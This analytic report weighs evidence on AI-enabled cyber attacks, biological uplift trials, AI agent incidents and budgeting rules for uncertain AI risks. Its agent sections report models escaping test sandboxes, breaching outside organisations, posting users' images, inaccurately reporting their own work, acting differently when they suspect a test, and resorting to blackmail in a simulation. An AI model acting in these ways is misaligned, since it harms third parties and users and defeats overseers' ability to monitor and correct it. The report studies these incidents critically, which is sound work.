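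Roth also points out that an alarm can sound in seconds, but deciding to shut down an important system can take an hour. Faster attacks could therefore do more damage per break-in where managers decide slowly. The invented example leaves out this possibility.

For now, the attackers' speed makes them easier to detect. Help Net Security reports that people who use these frameworks give up stealth, and Ireland's cyber security agency expects the agents to trigger decoys that no legitimate user would touch. The British guidance also recommends decoys, along with limits on how many requests one account can make. These defences target high-volume attacks and could lower their success rate without anyone having to build a better AI. They may work less well once attackers learn to slow down.

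### Reading the incident counts

Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, reports the British prime minister as saying that the NCSC logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That would make November's count more than six times the monthly average for that period. But Burnham gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 2 attacks a month to 13 or from 200 to 1,300.

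Better reporting could explain some of the rise. On 24 November the NCSC published guidance on how organisations can recognise attacks by AI agents, and other countries' agencies did much the same within a few weeks. Suppose 200 such attacks happen every month. If victims recognise and report 5% of them before the guidance and 40% after weeks of publicity, the agency's monthly count rises from 10 to 80, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

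Other changes will also tend to raise the number of reported attacks. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations when they may have been attacked, rose by 52% in a year, so more victims will find out about attacks on them. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If Parliament passes it, the number of reports will probably rise sharply, and some newspapers will probably describe this as an increase in attacks.

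A count of AI-assisted attacks can also rise because criminals switch to AI tools. If a gang carried out 100 attacks by hand last year and carries out 100 with an AI agent this year, the AI count goes up by 100 but the total number of attacks stays the same. The count can be too low as well, because when a criminal uses a model only to write a convincing email, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

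The total number of serious attacks would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the British totals are confusing. In the year to 31 August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were "nationally significant". The year before, 204 out of 429 incidents were nationally significant, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. On the face of it, serious attacks fell by about 60% while AI models were getting much better at hacking.

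Sceptics have two reasons to be cautious about using that comparison. In April 2026 Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the number of nationally significant incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. At the earlier rate there would have been about 130 by then, so a total of 80 for the whole year is plausible only if the rate had already fallen a great deal or the agency had changed how it counts. The NCSC's year also ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began, so its totals can't show the effect of that rise.

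### The forecast for 2028

In the same review, the NCSC forecast that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. IBTimes UK reports that the agency judged this "highly likely", while techUK reports "likely". On the British probability yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80–90% and "likely" means about 55–75%, so a reader's idea of the danger depends on which summary they read.

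Newspapers and trade sites also broadened the claim. ITPro said British infrastructure would suffer "repeated" AI-powered attacks within two years, which is much worse than one ransomware case. Horne had made a related forecast in June that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale", according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the defence think tank RUSI.

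The ransomware forecast could come true without much extra harm. If a gang used AI to write part of its malware and locked up a water company's billing system, the forecast would be correct, even though the gang might have done the same with malware it bought. The June version would better test whether AI makes things worse, because it concerns scale, but someone would have to decide beforehand how many attacks count as "at scale".

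### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other department. On the night of 26 November 2026 it detected a cyber incident and began taking online services down as a precaution. On 28 November it confirmed a deliberate attack, which it described as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The services were still down on 1 December.

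The known damage was limited. Pensions and benefits arrived as normal, and the department found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information. Some people could not attend appointments or report a change in their circumstances, and the department promised not to penalise them. Much of the disruption came from the department's decision to switch systems off. That disruption still counts as harm from the attack, but it reflects the department's caution more than the attackers' abilities.

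The evidence that AI was involved in the attack is thin. The government said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the attack's "speed and nature" suggested the use of AI tools. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told MPs he believed AI tools had enabled it. The prime minister went further and said the government was confirming this. IBTimes UK cautions against treating this assessment as a completed forensic finding.

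Speed alone is weak evidence that an attack used AI, because since the 1980s ordinary scripts have attacked computers faster than any person could type. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of attacks on departments like this one use AI agents, and that 90% of those attacks are very fast, compared with 30% of the rest. Out of 100 attacks, 27 would be fast and use AI, while 21 would be fast without it. A fast attack would then have a 56% chance of involving AI, which a British analyst would call "likely" but not confirmed. The government may be using the word "nature" to refer to much better evidence, such as records of the attacker reading error messages and changing its approach within seconds, which a simple script can't do.

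Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that the government had not named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment. Nobody had explained whether AI helped human hackers or ran the intrusion on its own. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) adds that the public did not know how the attackers got in, and that Canada made a similar claim the same day about a breach of its export-permit system. The two governments may have seen the same kind of attack, or their officials may have spent November reading about AI agents and begun to assume that fast attacks involved them.

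Even solid proof that the attackers used AI would not show how much of the harm AI caused. If they came in through an old weakness, a patient person might have done the same thing. But perhaps no person would have bothered, in which case AI caused the whole loss. Britain had also suffered serious damage without AI agents. In 2025, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, hackers disrupted the car maker Jaguar Land Rover so badly that the NCSC uses the case in its latest review to show how severe and prolonged the effects of an attack can be.

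### What would settle the matter

AISI could run its 32-step attack again with defenders on duty and publish how often each model finishes. It could also give the same task to people of moderate skill, half with an AI model and half with ordinary hacking tools. That would measure uplift, meaning how much the AI model improves on ordinary tools, which neither the current test nor the GTG-1002 report measures. Warner's claim would be easier to check. Without revealing the flaws, the NSA could say where Mythos started, whether it got into the systems or only found flaws in them, and whether anyone was defending them.

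In the DWP case, it would be most useful for the investigators to publish how the attacker got in. If the attacker used a stolen password, simple precautions would probably have stopped the attack, whether a person or an AI was behind it. It would also help to publish their reasons for blaming AI, especially any evidence that the attacker adapted faster than a person could.

It is harder to tell whether AI is adding to the total damage. The NCSC's next annual review should cover September 2026 to August 2027, the first full year since the rise began. To help answer the question, it would have to count all serious attacks, with or without AI, by the same rules as the year before, and show how many were reported only because of new reporting duties. Insurers' records of victims' losses would be better evidence, because a payout depends much less on whether anyone noticed that AI was used.

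If AI-assisted attacks keep multiplying while total attacks and losses stay flat, criminals are mostly replacing older tools with AI, and the sceptics are right about harm so far. If losses climb fastest among small organisations that attackers used to ignore, that would support Roth's account and make it very hard to keep saying that the near-term cyber threat is overstated.

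## What the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control shows

Investigators can count ransomware attacks, but no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that is why well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be. The absence of attacks is only slightly reassuring, because biological attacks were very rare before AI too. Suppose, for illustration, that one happened every ten years on average before AI, and that AI has doubled the rate. The chance of three years without an attack would still be 55%, compared with 74% if AI had changed nothing. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

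### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, while the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who marked the samples didn't know which group they came from.

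The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI is useless. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

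Hong and colleagues then combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.) If 20 in 100 novices can do a task unaided, about 28 could do it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. The model gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps at least a little. Officials would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no difference" or to quote 1.42 as an established fact. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

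The trial does count against a very large effect. Active Site's plain summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect". Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and a true rate of 27% is very hard to reconcile with 4 successes out of 77. One of the people who ran the trial wrote for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. However, the forecasters expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, and that ratio is still inside both intervals. They may therefore have been right about how much AI helps, even though they clearly overestimated how often novices succeed.

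Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model or other resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading instructions.

The trial's tasks were easier than a real attempt because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials without attracting attention. But they could use AI only during the sessions and had only four hours of training with it, while a determined person could practise for a year.

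### Newer models, and the steps they can't do

The participants used the best models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, researchers from the non-profit SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models had often given wrong advice in the DNA task, even on steps that need only a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but only 29 then used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

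If better advice had led all 60 to the right approach and 41% had still succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right approach may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial may well understate what a novice could do now.

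Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR's contributor wants a new one about every six months. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, with no laboratory work, of whether the AI company's Beam model helps novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than another model, Kimi K3, does. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift", but a study like this can't rule out uplift. The report itself says that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier and gave no statistically significant result.

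Computer-based tests show much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. But novices don't get all the useful information a model can provide. On a test of practical virology, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If novices learn to ask better questions, uplift could rise even without better models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, add that many of these tests no longer provide useful information about new models, though recent models have improved on some of the hardest tasks.

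Whether AI's help leads to a real biological weapon depends partly on how many steps have to succeed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that if seven steps in a row each have a 50% chance of working, all seven will succeed less than 1% of the time. She thinks AI helps a lot with planning, but that most of the other steps depend on equipment, materials and hands-on skill.

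The same multiplication can work against her argument. If AI raises the chance of success at one of the seven steps from 50% to 71%, a 1.42-fold uplift, the chance of completing all seven rises only from 0.8% to 1.1%. If AI gives the same uplift at every step, the chance rises to about 9%. The trial showed no sign of compounding, since the estimated uplift for the three core tasks together was 1.32-fold. But that estimate covers only three tasks and has a wide interval, so it can't rule compounding out.

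Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio dispute how much practice is needed. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports both sides. Most participants with AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But so did 55% of those without AI, and very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

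### Companies that judge their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

The Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That concern is compatible with the trial, whose interval runs from slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold benefit and so doesn't rule out substantial help either.

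It has become harder to judge whether a model crosses the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In November it tested Mythos 5.2 with expert teams, who had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. This evidence suggests that the model is a fast research assistant with bad judgement, still some way from replacing a leading weapons scientist.

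The blogger agrees with Anthropic's verdict but wants to know what score would have changed it. That is a serious omission, because the threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on an ordinary reading the new test is harder to meet. A model that saves an expert team three weeks might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

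Anthropic writes the threshold, designs the tests and interprets the results. Crossing the threshold would presumably oblige it to adopt costlier safeguards. Outsiders can comment on what it publishes. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. These are expensive for anyone else to repeat.

The safeguards have also had gaps. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the filters had been off for those chats for 11 months and that Anthropic had downgraded a verdict it gave in February. This came from Anthropic's own risk report, so the company does publish some findings that embarrass it, but an outsider can't tell what else an independent inspector would have found.

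There is also some evidence of worrying use. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). That description is broad, since much of a vaccine researcher's work could also support a weapon. We can't use the trial to judge this case, because its participants were beginners. METR's contributor expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is difficult to define.

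### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The risks of biological weapons and loss of control would combine if an AI agent began dangerous biological work that nobody had asked for. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that this has happened. However, agents have done other things without permission, including in several documented cases from the summer of 2026.

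The attack on Hugging Face arose from a cyber security evaluation at OpenAI and lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 700 agents took part, out of a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the agents also compromised outside accounts. This is the best-verified of the incidents because the victim, the developer and outside investigators have all described it.

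For anyone worried about loss of control, the time it took to trace the attack matters more than the damage it did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Until then, the people best placed to stop the agents did not know they needed to.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The evidence for all of this comes mainly from Anthropic.

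OpenAI has since admitted to more cases. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists incidents in which models escaped their test environments and broke into Australia's Medicare system, a packaging service for Ruby programs and a German coding forum. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases of its agents taking images that users had given ChatGPT and posting them on photo-sharing websites. The harm from those posts was small compared with the catastrophes people fear, but it affected customers who had only uploaded a picture.

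UK AISI provides evidence from outside the companies and, like CISA, has no model to sell. It ran 122 tests itself and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, or about one for every six runs. The count measures how often models took such actions, but not how much harm the same actions would have done in a real system.

Britain's NCSC responded to the summer's incidents on 4 August. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, spoke of "unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". He called for real-time oversight and said that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough, which fits what happened at OpenAI. The statement is good evidence that the NCSC took the incidents seriously. But the UK Defence Journal reports that the agency discussed no individual cases, so the statement doesn't independently confirm any of the companies' accounts.

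### A shelved model and a "low" rating

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes inaccurately reported what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These are OpenAI's own findings, and the reports describe no outside victim. But shelving the model was costly, as was the training pause, so OpenAI probably believed them.

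A week earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low". The rating covers only catastrophes, so it is compatible with the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July and with further break-ins.

"Low" is hard to interpret, however, because it isn't tied to a range of probability, as a British analyst's "unlikely" is. In July Anthropic rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Opus 5, as "very low" and said it had rated Fable 5 the same way, although its June document on Fable 5 says "low". If the company uses the two terms loosely, outsiders shouldn't read much into a change from one to the other.

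Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning behind the rating. One of its main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but two of the four arguments for that claim conclude only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can together make a strong one if they are independent. Two checks that each miss a fault 30% of the time would both miss it only 9% of the time if they fail for unrelated reasons, but the figure could stay at 30% if they share a blind spot. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic itself names, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

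Anthropic went further on 30 November and postponed training its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Meanwhile, the company is moving dozens of staff to security and monitoring. Its shares rose 8% at about the same time, so a delay may cost a company less than it seems.

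### Faulty tests or a general problem

The incidents can be read as engineering mistakes. Most of the known break-ins happened during tests or training, where companies had given agents hard goals in environments that were not properly sealed. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly focused on how the test was scored, so their behavior looks more like cheating than an attempt to escape.

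Anthropic's later results support this reading. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate a model. Most could be solved only by going outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such a large drop within a few months suggests that developers can fix this tendency.

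The incidents may instead be early signs of a general problem with capable agents. Two rival companies encountered it with different models within a few months. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests a cause. Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that OpenAI finds it hard to encourage this persistence while keeping an agent within its limits. If persistence and overreach come from the same training, every developer that wants a useful agent will face the problem. The House of Lords Library describes an earlier hint of it, a 2025 study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and disobeyed commands while working in a simulated company.

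People who favour the second reading can also question the fall to 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test 85% of the time and always behaves well when it does, but leaves the sandbox 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its measured rate would be 3%, but its rate in real work could be close to 20% if it rarely suspected a test there.

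Anthropic could check this by separating the runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test from the rest, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. A rate near 3% in both groups, and in records of customers' ordinary use, would favour the first reading. A year in which properly sealed tests produced no new break-ins, and more capable models stayed within their limits even in weakened sandboxes, would also favour it. Sealing the tests alone wouldn't settle the question, because a good sandbox prevents harm even if the model still tries to leave.

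The strongest support for the second reading would be incidents in ordinary work, where nobody had asked an agent to attack anything and the restrictions were correctly set up. Several companies would need to report such incidents, at rates that rise as models improve. The images that OpenAI's agents posted online may be such a case. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to say what those agents had been told to do and whether they were working for customers or taking part in a test.

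## How much weight an uncertain future danger should get

A minister setting next year's budget has to decide before AI companies report another year of incidents. Her advisers disagree about how likely a future disaster is, and the money she might spend on preventing it could also go to hospitals that criminals are attacking now. She may never find out which adviser was right about the probability, but she can often set the budget without knowing.

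### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have long used a rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. If a danger has probability p and would cause a loss of L, a government that does nothing loses pL on average. Protection that would prevent this loss costs C whether or not the danger occurs, so it is worth buying if pL is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C/L.

As an invented example, a programme to secure power stations against AI agents costs £2 billion and would avert a loss of £100 billion, so the threshold for funding it is a 2% chance of disaster. One adviser puts the chance at 5% and another at 30%, which means expected losses of £5 billion and £30 billion without the programme. Both would fund it, because both figures are well above £2 billion. A third adviser who puts the chance at 1% would vote against. The minister therefore only has to find out whether the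 chance is above 2%, which is easier than estimating it precisely.

The first two advisers would disagree if protection cost much more. At £10 billion the threshold is 10%, and the adviser who puts the chance at 5% would object. The threshold also rises if the protection is weak, because L counts only the damage the programme prevents. If the £2 billion programme would prevent only half of the damage, the chance has to be above 4%.

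### Adding the cost of a false alarm

If the minister also warns the public and nothing happens, people may trust her less next time. Call that cost F. She then faces four possible outcomes:

| | The danger comes | The danger doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| She warns and protects | C | C + F |
| She does nothing | L | 0 |

Acting now costs C + (1 − p)F on average, so the rule becomes pL > C + (1 − p)F, which means p must be greater than (C + F)/(L + F). If F is £3 billion, the threshold is 5/103, or about 4.9%. The adviser who says 5% still narrowly supports the programme, since she expects it to save £5 billion and cost £4.85 billion. She would oppose it if F were £4 billion. The adviser who says 30% would support it unless F exceeded £40 billion.

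Nobody knows F precisely, partly because it depends on whether false alarms reduce trust. F may also apply when the protection works, since the public sees only that nothing happened. The minister then incurs F whether or not the danger was real, and the threshold is 5%. But silence can also damage her credibility if the disaster comes and people learn that she knew about the danger. Including that damage in L lowers the threshold.

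She can sometimes avoid F. Engineers can replace the computers in a power station without a public warning about machines that escape human control, so the threshold goes back to 2%. A danger with a 3% chance would then justify the work but not a public warning. She can't avoid F when the protection needs the public's help, for instance if millions of people have to update their own devices.

### When a present threat needs the same money

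So far the minister has compared the programme with doing nothing. She could also spend the £2 billion on new hospital computers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these have a 90% chance of preventing £6 billion in ransomware losses, which is worth £5.4 billion on average. The power station programme is worth more than that only if the probability is above 5.4%.

The adviser who says 5% now prefers the hospitals, while the one who says 30% still prefers the power stations. Both advisers think each project is worth more than it costs, so their disagreement about probability matters only when the budget can't cover both projects. The distraction argument relies on the assumption that this is common.

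Average losses also don't reflect how much harm a single large loss would do. People buy house insurance even though they expect to pay the insurer more than they get back, because losing a house would ruin them. A minister who thinks this way would favour the power stations, since the country can absorb a loss of £6 billion more easily than one of £100 billion. But she may also prefer to spend money where she has years of insurance claims as evidence, which favours the hospitals. The cost-loss rule doesn't include a way to weigh these two kinds of caution against each other.

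### Lead time

The rule also doesn't account for how long protection takes to build. Cryptographers have a way to do this, because they have spent years preparing for large quantum computers. Nobody has built one yet, but it could break much of the encryption that protects payments and government messages. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, compared three numbers: the years that a secret must last (x), the years needed to switch to safer encryption (y), and the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind (z). An organisation is safe only if x + y is less than z. If x + y is greater than z, the organisation is already late and should start switching now.

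The first number matters because a spy can copy an encrypted message today and store it until a machine can read it. A health service, for example, might have to keep patients' records secret for 10 years and need 8 years to move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. If the code-breaking machine is 15 years away, the health service is three years late, because 10 + 8 is 18. If it starts today, it will finish in year 8. A record it sends in year 7 under the old encryption must stay secret until year 17, but a spy who copied it can read it in year 15. Most people would think an 8-year project had plenty of time if the machine was 15 years away.

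For most AI dangers, x is zero, because a criminal can't use a future model to attack a power station today. So only y and z matter, as they did for the electricity company with the old substation computers.

Mosca's inequality treats z, the time until quantum computers can break current encryption, as a known number, though Mosca wrote that nobody can predict exactly when such computers will arrive. To combine the inequality with the cost-loss rule, officials can use the probability that the danger arrives after a defence started now would begin to help but before one started later would. If a defence takes four years to build and the danger comes in two, the money spent on it is wasted. Officials who strongly believe that disaster is very close therefore have a reason to choose quick, crude defences over slow, thorough ones.

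### The National Risk Register

The British government has to compare dangers like these in practice. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural disasters over the next five years, but of malicious risks such as cyber attacks over only two, because those threats change faster. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the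 international order and the environment.

Both scores describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, that means a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, which covers an earlier edition, defines likelihood as the chance that this scenario happens at least once in the period, so a smaller flood doesn't count. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, is scored as catastrophic and given a 5–25% chance of happening.

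AI appears in the register as something that makes other risks worse, for example by automating cyber attacks and letting less skilled people carry them out. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of these risks, which are assessed separately from those in the register.

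In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, that a third document, the technology department's own AI risk register, already covered such scenarios. When the new edition came out in July, the guide's summary of changes listed new entries on data infrastructure, digital failures and cyber attacks on water, but nothing on loss of control.

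Loss of control doesn't fit well in either of the main categories. If AI agents took over a payment system, the government would face an emergency, which is how the guide describes an acute risk. But officials would have to estimate the chance of it happening within two or five years. A danger that they expect in seven years would score very low, even if the defences also took seven years to build. Under Mosca's inequality, they would need to start building those defences immediately.

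The bands are also too wide for some decisions. The invented power station programme has a threshold of 2%, so it would waste money if the danger's likelihood were 1.5% and be well worth its cost at 4%, but both likelihoods score 3. At the top of the scale, a 30% danger and a 90% danger also get the same score. The register is designed for emergency planners, who need to know roughly which disasters to rehearse for, and it is less suited to budgeting.

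The government's habit of preparing for consequences that many risks share, whatever the cause, does help with disputed probabilities. A hospital's backup generator works equally well after a storm, an accident or an attack by AI agents. If generators are worth buying when the chance of a national blackout exceeds 2%, a 1% chance from AI wouldn't justify them, but a 3% chance from all other causes combined would. An adviser who thinks the AI danger is imaginary would therefore still agree to buy them.

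### What practitioners and experts estimate

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners about AI in 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 350 invitations led to 111 completed surveys. Of the people who completed it, 87% were working or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They answered more than 70 questions, 16 of them in interviews and the rest online.

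| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expect it by 2035 |
| When will AI far surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038; 20 respondents say never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers run from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents say 10% or more; most say less |
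| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% say below 1%; 26% say 5% or more; 24% are too uncertain to say |

The think tank recruited people through its professional networks and their recommendations, so people who already worry about AI are probably overrepresented, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. All respondents were in the United States. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked the company. That attack is the best-documented incident so far, so some respondents might answer differently now.

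The survey's timeline answers look close to a consensus, and the survey cites two forecasts from outside the security world with similar dates. But one of those forecasts, from the prediction site Metaculus, is about "weakly general" AI, which is an easier target than matching humans in every domain. The forecasts therefore support the survey's timeline less than the similar dates suggest.

Practitioners agree much less about the chance of losing control. Part of the spread from 15% to 75% may come from the question's wording, because "outside human control" could describe a few agents that escape a test for a weekend or a machine that nobody can ever switch off. An official who uses the cost-loss rule has to make sure that p and L refer to the same event. If she multiplies the 33% chance of losing control by the loss from a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, she will greatly overstate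 the danger, since most respondents put the chance of that catastrophe below 10%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The think tank claims that most respondents think the risk of catastrophe is at or above the level they find acceptable. The figure is 61%, but it covers only the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16% put it in the same range, so it could be slightly above or below the limit. One chart is wrongly headed as showing that "most experts" place the risk above their limit, when 25 of the 56 did.

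Respondents were also much more worried about adversaries misusing AI than about humans gradually ceding agency to it. When asked for the top three threats from AI to American security, 72% included misuse and 39% included ceding agency.

Another expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives higher numbers. Led by researchers at MIT, it asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. These risks presumably overlap, since the same disaster could count as both a cyber attack and a failure of oversight. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2031 would be about 85%, and few people act as though they believe that. The study's examples of catastrophe also differ greatly in severity and include both more than a million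 deaths and a loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths.

Even much lower estimates than these would be above the 2% threshold for the invented power station programme, provided that the experts had the same kind of disaster in mind. If a 10% estimate were four times too high, the chance would still be 2.5%.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

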